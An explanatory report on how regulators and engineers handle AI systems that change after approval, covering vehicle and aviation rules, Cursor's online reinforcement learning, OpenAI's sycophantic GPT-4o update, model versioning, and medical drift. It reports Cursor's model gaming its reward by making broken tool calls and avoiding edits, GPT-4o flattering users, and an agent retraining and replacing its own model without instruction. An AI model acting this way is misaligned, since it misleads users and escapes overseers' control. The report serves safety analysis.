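Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU legislation. For cars, UN Regulation 156 makes the manufacturer's update process part of the approval. An authority certifies the manufacturer's software update management system for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system, record the reasons, identify the vehicles it suits and make sure they stay safe if the installation fails.

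If an update affects characteristics the authority approved, such as the behaviour of the steering system, the maker needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Other updates can go ahead under the certified process. The authority therefore trusts the maker to sort its own updates, though it audits the process. This is closer to Harrison.ai's request than to the FDA's plan. The approved software has an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car has.

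Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. A network that adjusts its weights while driving installs no package, so there is nothing to assess and no new version to identify. The procedure works well for frequent releases of frozen models, but it can't be used to approve learning on the road.

Under aviation law, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, which includes weight, strength, reliability and operating characteristics. Every other change is major. EASA lets approved design organisations handle minor changes themselves, but major ones generally need the agency's approval. Under its guidance, a change to level A or B software is normally major if a failure would have serious effects, unless the change only moves a parameter within a range the developer has already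 verified.

That exception is the closest aviation comes to approving a change in advance, and it rests on the same reasoning as a bounded fuel correction. An applicant could cite it to support one or two adaptive parameters with fully verified ranges, but not a retrained network. Even then it would be only an analogy, because the guidance covers changes that an organisation makes and classifies, not adjustments by a controller in flight.

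### Renewed testing of weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, has the strictest rule on changes through learning. Under the January 2023 version, a system whose operating state changes, for instance because of machine learning, must go through testing and evaluation again to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

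The directive does not forbid weapons that learn, and engineers can retrain a weapon between missions and test it before it returns to service. A weapon that changed its own weights during a mission could hardly comply, because nobody could repeat the evaluation before the weapon next selected a target. Agreeing on the test procedure in advance could shorten the work between missions, but the directive would still require the department to test the changed weapon.

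## Controlling assistants and agents that keep changing

The approval schemes for medical devices and vehicles assume that a maker knows when its product has changed. A company that builds an AI assistant into a factory or a hospital often can't know this, because most of the assistant runs on another company's computers. An assistant answers requests in conversation, and an agent also acts on them, for example by editing files or running programs. Both usually consist of a large language model combined with instructions, tools and stored text, and different people can change these parts at different times.

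### What changes in a deployed assistant

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that come before every conversation. Retrieved documents are texts that a program looks up and adds to a request. Routing means choosing which of several models will answer.

| Part | Who or what changes it | How often | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains and installs a new version | Every few hours to every few months | Release, if someone assesses it first |
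| System prompt and settings | The provider or the customer | Any day | Release |
| Safety filters and serving software | The provider | Any day, often without notice | Release |
| Tools | Whoever maintains each tool | With each tool's own updates | Release |
| Routing | A fixed rule picks a model; the provider can change the rule | Every request; now and then | Picking is neither; a new rule is a release |
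| Retrieved documents | The people who edit them | Constantly, for web pages | Neither, unless the assistant writes them |
| Memory | The assistant saves notes from its sessions | As often as every session | Learning in service |

A person who edits a service manual that the assistant consults is doing much the same as a technician calibrating an instrument. But if the assistant saves its own summaries in the same folder as the manual and reads them later, the folder serves as its memory. A router that follows a fixed rule resembles a gain schedule, but it would be learning if it adjusted that rule in response to users' reactions.

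Some of these changes barely count as releases. A person decided to make them, but the company that uses the assistant may get no notice or version number.

### Training on user feedback at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models that it retrains on its users' behaviour. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

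0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training adjusts the weights to make high-reward choices more likely and low-reward choices less likely.

This method, called policy gradient, needs reactions to the same version of the model that it is adjusting. After one update, the recorded reactions belong to the previous version, so Cursor has to give users the new version before the next update. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Safety standards require testing and approval before use, but this method trains the model through use, and a long pause for testing would make the data stale.

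C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new Tab model to 12 September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

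1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. A program turns billions of tokens (pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

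Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning course, dates the account to March 2026 and says the rewards reflect, for example, whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

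They also describe two faults in the rewards. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model could avoid the penalty for failing by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training encouraged such calls. In the second case, the model asked more and more clarifying questions and made fewer edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that each such fault amounts to a bug report, since real users soon notice a model that avoids the work. That is reasonable for a code editor, but with a robot that has to stop when a person comes close, the first sign of a fault might be an injury.

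Composer is best described as a rapid series of frozen models, because Cursor tests each version before release. By the FAA's definitions, a product updated this way would still be "learned" AI only if the tests in step 4 were a safety assessment, but Cursor's tests are about coding. The five-hour cycle leaves little time for a safety assessment, since even the impact analyses of ordinary code that Borg and colleagues studied could take about four hours.

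Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so two customers could have different weights under the same product name. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, but it ships the results as separate model updates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trains on user feedback, which can go wrong even when a company tests an update before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one such ChatGPT update. The company had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model since launching it in May 2024. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

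The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the problem worse, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

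The recorded tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this is weak evidence against sycophancy because people tend to like sycophantic answers. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

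OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was quicker, but it was also a new configuration, put together within hours.

OpenAI then decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and committed to announcing even small updates in future.

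An assessor would classify the episode as a faulty release. GPT-4o did not change its own weights while in use, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because it still had the previous version.

### Whether any leading assistant updates its weights continuously

As of late 2026, the product documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe discrete versions and give no sign that a leading assistant updates its weights continuously. Cursor's five-hour cycle is the closest known case.

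Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each Claude model ID, the name a customer's program uses to request a model, refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the ID exists. An improved version gets a new ID. Names without a date can mislead, because "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version but "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the newest dated version of that model.

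OpenAI also offers both fixed and changing versions of its models. *GPT-6 Astra* says that customers can use snapshots to "lock in a specific version". The alias "chat-latest" instead points to the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to that model on 6 August and 7 October 2026, and both times OpenAI recommended other models for production use. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users had asked for a dated version of an earlier ChatGPT alias. One of them wanted it so that published research would not depend on a model that might change. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes also list updates by date, such as one to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026.

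Google makes a weaker promise for its Gemini models, that stable versions "usually don't change". It also offers aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version.

All this comes from the providers, and customers cannot inspect the weights. The April 2025 update included subtle changes that were not disclosed, which shows that a list of announcements can be incomplete. But the fixed IDs are explicit commitments that many businesses depend on, so they are fairly good evidence that the weights behind them stay the same.

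### Changed behaviour with the same weights

An assistant's behaviour can change even when its model ID stays the same. Anthropic warns that request routing, safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests or answers) and the software that picks each word can all change under an existing ID, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour.

The differences can be large for some users. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, regularly gives the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the prompts that a model should answer. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous prompts. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month, while most of the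 other models stayed steady. SecureBio attributes both changes to blocking outside the model, because they came with changes in the number of requests stopped before the model could answer.

A biology laboratory would welcome the improvement in Opus 5.5, but the change would still invalidate the laboratory's acceptance test, which might have recorded that the assistant refuses a certain question.

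Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse in spring 2026 because of changes to the instructions and software around its underlying model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three of these changes.

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
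- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then repeated at every turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model in the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

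The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The word limits had passed weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests run afterwards. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and rolls out riskier changes gradually.

None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) with their own instructions. A company that wants a stable assistant therefore has a good reason to build on the API and control its own prompt, even though it has to do more of the work.

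### A procedure for integrators

An integrator is a company that builds someone else's model into its own product or plant. Suppose the packaging plant with the robot arm adds an assistant that answers technicians' questions from the service manuals. The laser scanner and a conventional controller would still stop the arm.

The integrator should pin the model version by using a fixed model ID, never an alias, and record the date when the provider will retire it. According to Google, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. OpenAI set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several older models. A version may be unavailable for a second plant even before it is retired. In September 2026, for example, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers already using them. Pinning therefore gives the integrator limited time to test the next version. That version needs full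 testing however the provider describes it, since OpenAI has counted changes in behaviour between snapshots as "backwards-compatible".

An integrator that needs the same version for the life of a machine can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. It can then keep the master copy that IEC 61508 requires, but it also has to protect that copy. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent given routine maintenance work had retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. The plant should store the weights where no agent can write to them and require a person to approve any installation.

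**Record one configuration.** The assistant's baseline is the whole combination, so one version number should cover all of it.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Full ID, provider and retirement date |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness and length limits |
| System prompt | The complete text |
| Tools | Names, versions and what each is permitted to do |
| Documents | A dated copy of every manual the assistant can search |
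| Memory | Whether it is on, what it contains and when it expires |

Web search should be off, because nobody can record a version of the web. If a technician corrects one page of a manual, the configuration gets a new version number.

If a technician tells the assistant that sensor 4 always reads low and can be ignored, and the assistant saves that as a note, it may give the same advice to the next shift after someone has replaced the sensor. The simplest remedy is to switch memory off between sessions. If the plant finds memory useful, it can instead restore the memory to its recorded contents every night, after saving a copy of the day's notes for anyone who later investigates a fault. An engineer can review the notes each month and add the correct ones to the manuals as a new release.

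**The integrator should rerun the acceptance tests after any change.** The integrator first needs to know how much the results vary when nothing changes. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on 150 mathematics problems with the same prompt and settings. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a difference of seven problems, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 percentage points. An engineer who compared two total scores could easily have reported a regression that did not exist. When Arnob compared the runs problem by problem with McNemar's test, no pair differed significantly.

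The plant should also run the tests every week even if it has changed nothing, because the provider can change its filters without telling anyone. A single dangerous answer, such as advice to bypass the scanner, should count as a failed test even if the average score is good.

**An assistant whose version cannot be pinned should not be part of the safety function.** If 300 test answers include no dangerous ones, the 3/*n* rule implies only that the rate of dangerous answers is probably below 1%. If technicians ask 40 questions a day, a 1% rate would still mean one dangerous answer every two or three days. The test result also no longer applies once the provider changes something, and for most hosted assistants the integrator can pin the weights but not the filters or the serving software. Separate equipment therefore has to keep people safe whatever the assistant answers.

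The assistant can also affect safety indirectly. If it could set the robot's speed or route, the scanner might have to stop the arm more often, which would put the assistant at TR 5469's usage level C. The plant can avoid this by giving the assistant no write access to the robot and having a technician enter any setting it proposes, within limits that the controller enforces. A technician can also believe a confident wrong answer, so work on the scanner itself should follow the printed procedure.

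### Government testing before release

Governments that test AI models before release face the same difficulty, since a test result applies only to the version tested. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or permission.

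This arrangement assumes a finished model with a release date. At Cursor's pace, a developer could produce 144 new versions in 30 days. The order does not mention later updates, so it leaves open whether a developer should resubmit a model after retraining it or giving it new tools. The AI Act at least has a rule for which changes require a new assessment.

The details of the White House framework for testing AI models might settle this, but outsiders can't check them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that "covered frontier model" has no public definition, and that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets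 it. The Federation proposes independent assessors, who could catch errors in a test but would also need a rule about which updates to test again.

Testing a model before release is still useful, because its underlying abilities depend heavily on its weights. But the test is less reliable for predicting what the public can get from the model months later. SecureBio's results show that the filters around a model can become looser or stricter while the model's name stays the same.

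Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it and the developer can't recall the copies. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models out of the framework.

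## Arguments for and against allowing learning in service

People who want regulators to allow learning in service argue that freezing a model also causes harm, because conditions change, known errors remain until the next release, and one version has to serve places that differ. Opponents reply that a system learning without supervision can learn wrong lessons as well as right ones. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which record both what a model predicted and what happened to the patient.

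### What drift does to frozen models

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The table uses two measures, AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who turns out to have the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

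| What the system predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after the first six months | Calibration slope, before and after | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on a ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

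All four got worse. The decline was associated more with missing or late inputs, such as recent laboratory results, than with changes in the patients. Kopanitsa did not measure harm to patients, but drift can force a hospital to stop using its model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic.

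Drift is not inevitable, though. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that predicts which US veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. It found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 the share of flagged veterans who died or entered hospital had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms had risen by about 18,000.

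### Whether learning in service would have helped

The veterans' score is a weaker argument for learning than it looks. The analysis always flagged the top tenth of veterans, while the share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The flagged group included about 48% of those people in both years. At that rate, the drop in cases alone would have lowered the share of flagged veterans who died or entered hospital from 18.3% to about 14.4%, so a model that kept learning could have recovered very little.

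In one breast screening case, changing a threshold was enough to correct an AI product without learning in service. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes an upgrade to X-ray equipment software that tripled the share of women a commercial AI product would recall for more tests. Resetting the product's decision threshold cut recalls from 47.7% to 13.0%. A person can change the threshold, test it on stored images and release it. The AI could hardly have learned the correction from outcomes, because it can take years to find out whether a scan that looked normal really was normal.

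Retraining helped in a simulated deployment at seven Toronto hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict deaths on records from 2010 to 2018, then ran it on records from 2019 and 2020. During the pandemic, a version they updated whenever a monitor detected a shift in the data did better than a locked one. But the best schedule was an update every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of records. That leaves time to test each version, so the result supports regular releases at least as well as it supports learning in service.

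One drawback of freezing is that a whole fleet repeats the same errors until the next release, but learning in each vehicle would not help with the rare ones. A car that drives 50 km a day meets a once-per-million-kilometre event about once in 55 years, so it would almost never use what it learned from one. Pooling the fleet's experience solves that problem, and makers can already do it with retraining.

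Users may also come to expect constant improvement from commercial software because products such as Tesla's driving software and Cursor's coding model improve through frequent releases of fixed versions. This expectation is a reason to make safety testing faster, but it is a weak argument for letting products change without testing.

The best argument for relaxing the rule is that conditions differ from one place or person to another. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) checked 498 British breast X-ray machines and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. A maker can't easily test an AI product on every combination of model and software version. People differ even more than machines do, and no central release can be tuned to each patient. According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance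 of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023), one of the main benefits of medical devices that learn is that they can adapt to an individual patient's body as it changes over a lifetime.

### Learning the wrong lesson from success

A useful medical model changes the data it would learn from. Suppose it flags a group of patients who would have a 30% risk of dying without extra treatment. Doctors give them the extra treatment, and only 20% die. If the model then learns from these records, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the warnings stop, the extra treatment probably stops too, and the death rate goes back up to 30%.

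ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of this effect using about 130,000 critical-care admissions. After one round of use and retraining, a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms. Using one model also made the data less reliable for building another. When a hospital used a kidney-injury model first, a model built afterwards to predict deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

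*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that losing accuracy can be a sign that it is helping them. A device that adjusts itself to reduce its errors could therefore unlearn the behaviour that made it useful.

This problem affects retrained releases too, and a test set collected after deployment has the same bias. But releases give engineers a chance to think about the problem. Hatherley and Sparrow recall a model that rated asthma patients with pneumonia as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. People spotted the error before doctors were using the model, whereas a model that learned the same pattern in service would already be advising them.

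### Hostile data, forgetting and divergence

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that an attack on a frozen model spoils only the outputs the attacker tampers with, whereas hostile data fed to a learning model can affect every later use. They offer no experiment, but the reasoning applies to any system that stores what it learns, even if the bad data is accidental. Suppose a film of grease makes the packaging robot's laser scanner read 10 cm too far for a week. The bad readings would not change a frozen distance-estimating network, but a learning network would train on them and, after someone cleaned the scanner, would still overestimate distances until enough good readings had corrected it.

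New learning can also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues saw it when they trained for too long at each update. In a separate test, the more they tuned a model on data from community hospitals, the worse it did at academic ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an experiment with intensive-care records where repeated updates could raise the false alarm rate while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than small updates on recent data. This counts against learning in service because a device in the field usually has only recent data.

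An assistant's safety training may erode in a similar way. The withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can weaken a restraint from earlier training, and Usama and Qadir's medical update also changed answers on other subjects. Neither result is a measure of a model's willingness to answer dangerous requests, so they show how erosion could happen but not how much to expect.

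Units that learn separately will come to behave differently, and Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that regulators would have to monitor every copy. If each of 500 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of learning something dangerous, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. A frozen model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault will probably have none, but if it has one, all 500 robots have it. The average number of faulty robots is the same in both cases, but the shared fault is much easier to find. If a fault appears once per 1,000 days of operation, it will appear about every two days when all 500 robots have it, but may take almost three years to appear when only one does.

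Makers could keep units from diverging by combining what they all learn and sending the same result to each, a method called federated learning. But one bad lesson would then reach the whole fleet, and the units would lose the benefit of adapting to their own sites.

Accident investigation is a smaller obstacle. NASA's engineers explained the F-15's oscillations by examining the weights the aircraft had recorded. A network with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, so saving a copy every hour uses less than 100 megabytes a day. If the learning is deterministic, investigators can reconstruct the weights between copies by replaying the recorded inputs. Finding out why the network learned the wrong thing is harder, because the cause may be data from months earlier.

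### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Some researchers propose a middle position, in which the safety argument is continually revised using operating data. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea with an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view, in which a safety argument should rarely need updating, and having to change it after the system enters service suggests that it was invalid from the start.

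Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect measurements made in operation to the risk model behind the safety case, using an aircraft that taxis by itself. Suppose the safety case assumes that its cameras lose the centreline once in 1,000 runs, and the engineers' confidence in this is worth 2 events in 2,000 runs. The next 500 runs bring 3 events. A simple Bayesian update gives

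new estimate = (2 + 3) ÷ (2,000 + 500) = 1 in 500

If the emergency brake fails in one of every 100 such cases, the estimated risk of leaving the taxiway doubles, from one in 100,000 runs to one in 50,000. The operator can then restrict taxiing before an accident happens.

This works well for a frozen system in a changing world. If the camera system were also learning, the 2,000 earlier runs would come from weights that no longer exist, and even the latest 500 would come from a mix of versions. If the engineers discarded the old evidence, they would have almost nothing to base an estimate on.

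Work from 2026 has improved how safety evidence is tracked more than it has solved this problem. *CUBICS* (2026) argues that run-time checks usually report only whether the system broke a limit, not its probability of failure. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) offers one way to turn operating data into a level of confidence. For AI systems that keep changing, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several problems, including too much incoming evidence, arguments that are difficult to update automatically and a lack of common standards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certification over a system's whole life as an open research challenge. Eide and Holt would limit learning systems to a range of changes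 approved in advance, much like the FDA's change control plans. This again raises the question of how to test that range.

### Who approves each change

If an engineer approves every change before it takes effect, the product is a frozen model with frequent releases. Otherwise a rule has to approve changes, and its approvals are only as reliable as the test it applies.

*AEGIS* shows what such a rule might look like. It assessed a sepsis model 11 times against the fixed records of 4,067 patients. Its rule rejects any version that finds fewer than 65% of sepsis cases, and sends a version to clinicians if it finds at least 65% but fewer than 66%. Even if all 4,067 patients had sepsis, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is wider than this one-point band, so chance could easily determine whether a clinician sees a doubtful version.

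Hospitals are not well prepared for that task either. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds that practical standards for when to act, how often to review and who is accountable are still incomplete. In one review it cites, 84% of frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. The title of an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, describes the gap.

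### From a harmful update to its detection

A harmful update does damage until someone notices it. The diagnostic system that Kopanitsa studied made 96,000 predictions in 18 to 24 months, about 130 to 175 a day, and confirmed diagnoses arrived two to eight weeks later. If such a system learned something harmful, it would make about 1,800 to 9,800 predictions before the first confirmed diagnoses arrived. It would take longer to distinguish a real decline in accuracy from chance.

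Kopanitsa found that missing and delayed inputs gave an earlier warning of drift, without waiting for outcomes. Those signals reveal changes in the hospital's data but not a bad update, because the inputs would look normal while the weights had changed. Running a frozen copy alongside the learning model would help, since engineers could investigate whenever their outputs differed, though they would still have to work out which was right.

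### Late updates against untested ones

Engineers can compare the two risks roughly. Waiting for tests costs

harm per day from the known error × days of testing

and testing saves, on average,

share of bad updates the tests catch × chance that an update is bad × harm per day if it is × days until someone notices

Suppose a known error hurts someone once every ten days and testing the fix takes 30 days, so three people are hurt during the wait. One update in 20 is bad, and a bad one hurts two people a day for 40 days before anyone notices. If the tests catch 80% of bad updates, they prevent an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × 2 × 40 = 3.2 injuries, and the choice is nearly even. If people would notice a bad update within 10 days, testing prevents only 0.8 injuries, and the maker should release the fix at once. A system that learns in service takes the risk of skipping these tests with every update.

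The averages don't show the difference in the worst case. In this example, a bad update that nobody tested injures 80 people before anyone notices. The harm from waiting is limited because the operator can switch the function off, as happened with the sepsis model in the pandemic. Doing without the function may still cause serious harm, but people usually understand that harm. The harm from an untested update has no such limit unless a separate monitor or a fixed bound provides one.

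| Fact about the application | Favours learning in service | Favours tested releases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Faster than the maker can test | Slow enough for a release every few months |
| Differences between units | Large, and particular to each user | Small, or within reach of a threshold setting |
| Feedback | Arrives quickly from an independent source | Arrives late, or depends on what the system did |
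| Worst harm before detection | A fixed limit keeps it small | Deaths or serious injuries |

Insulin controllers fit the middle column fairly well. Wearers differ, a sensor measures the effect of each dose within hours, and fixed limits cap the insulin. The controllers may not fit the last row, because a capped dose can still be dangerous for some wearers. A hospital's sepsis model belongs mostly in the right-hand column, because outcomes take days to confirm and depend on how doctors respond to its alerts.
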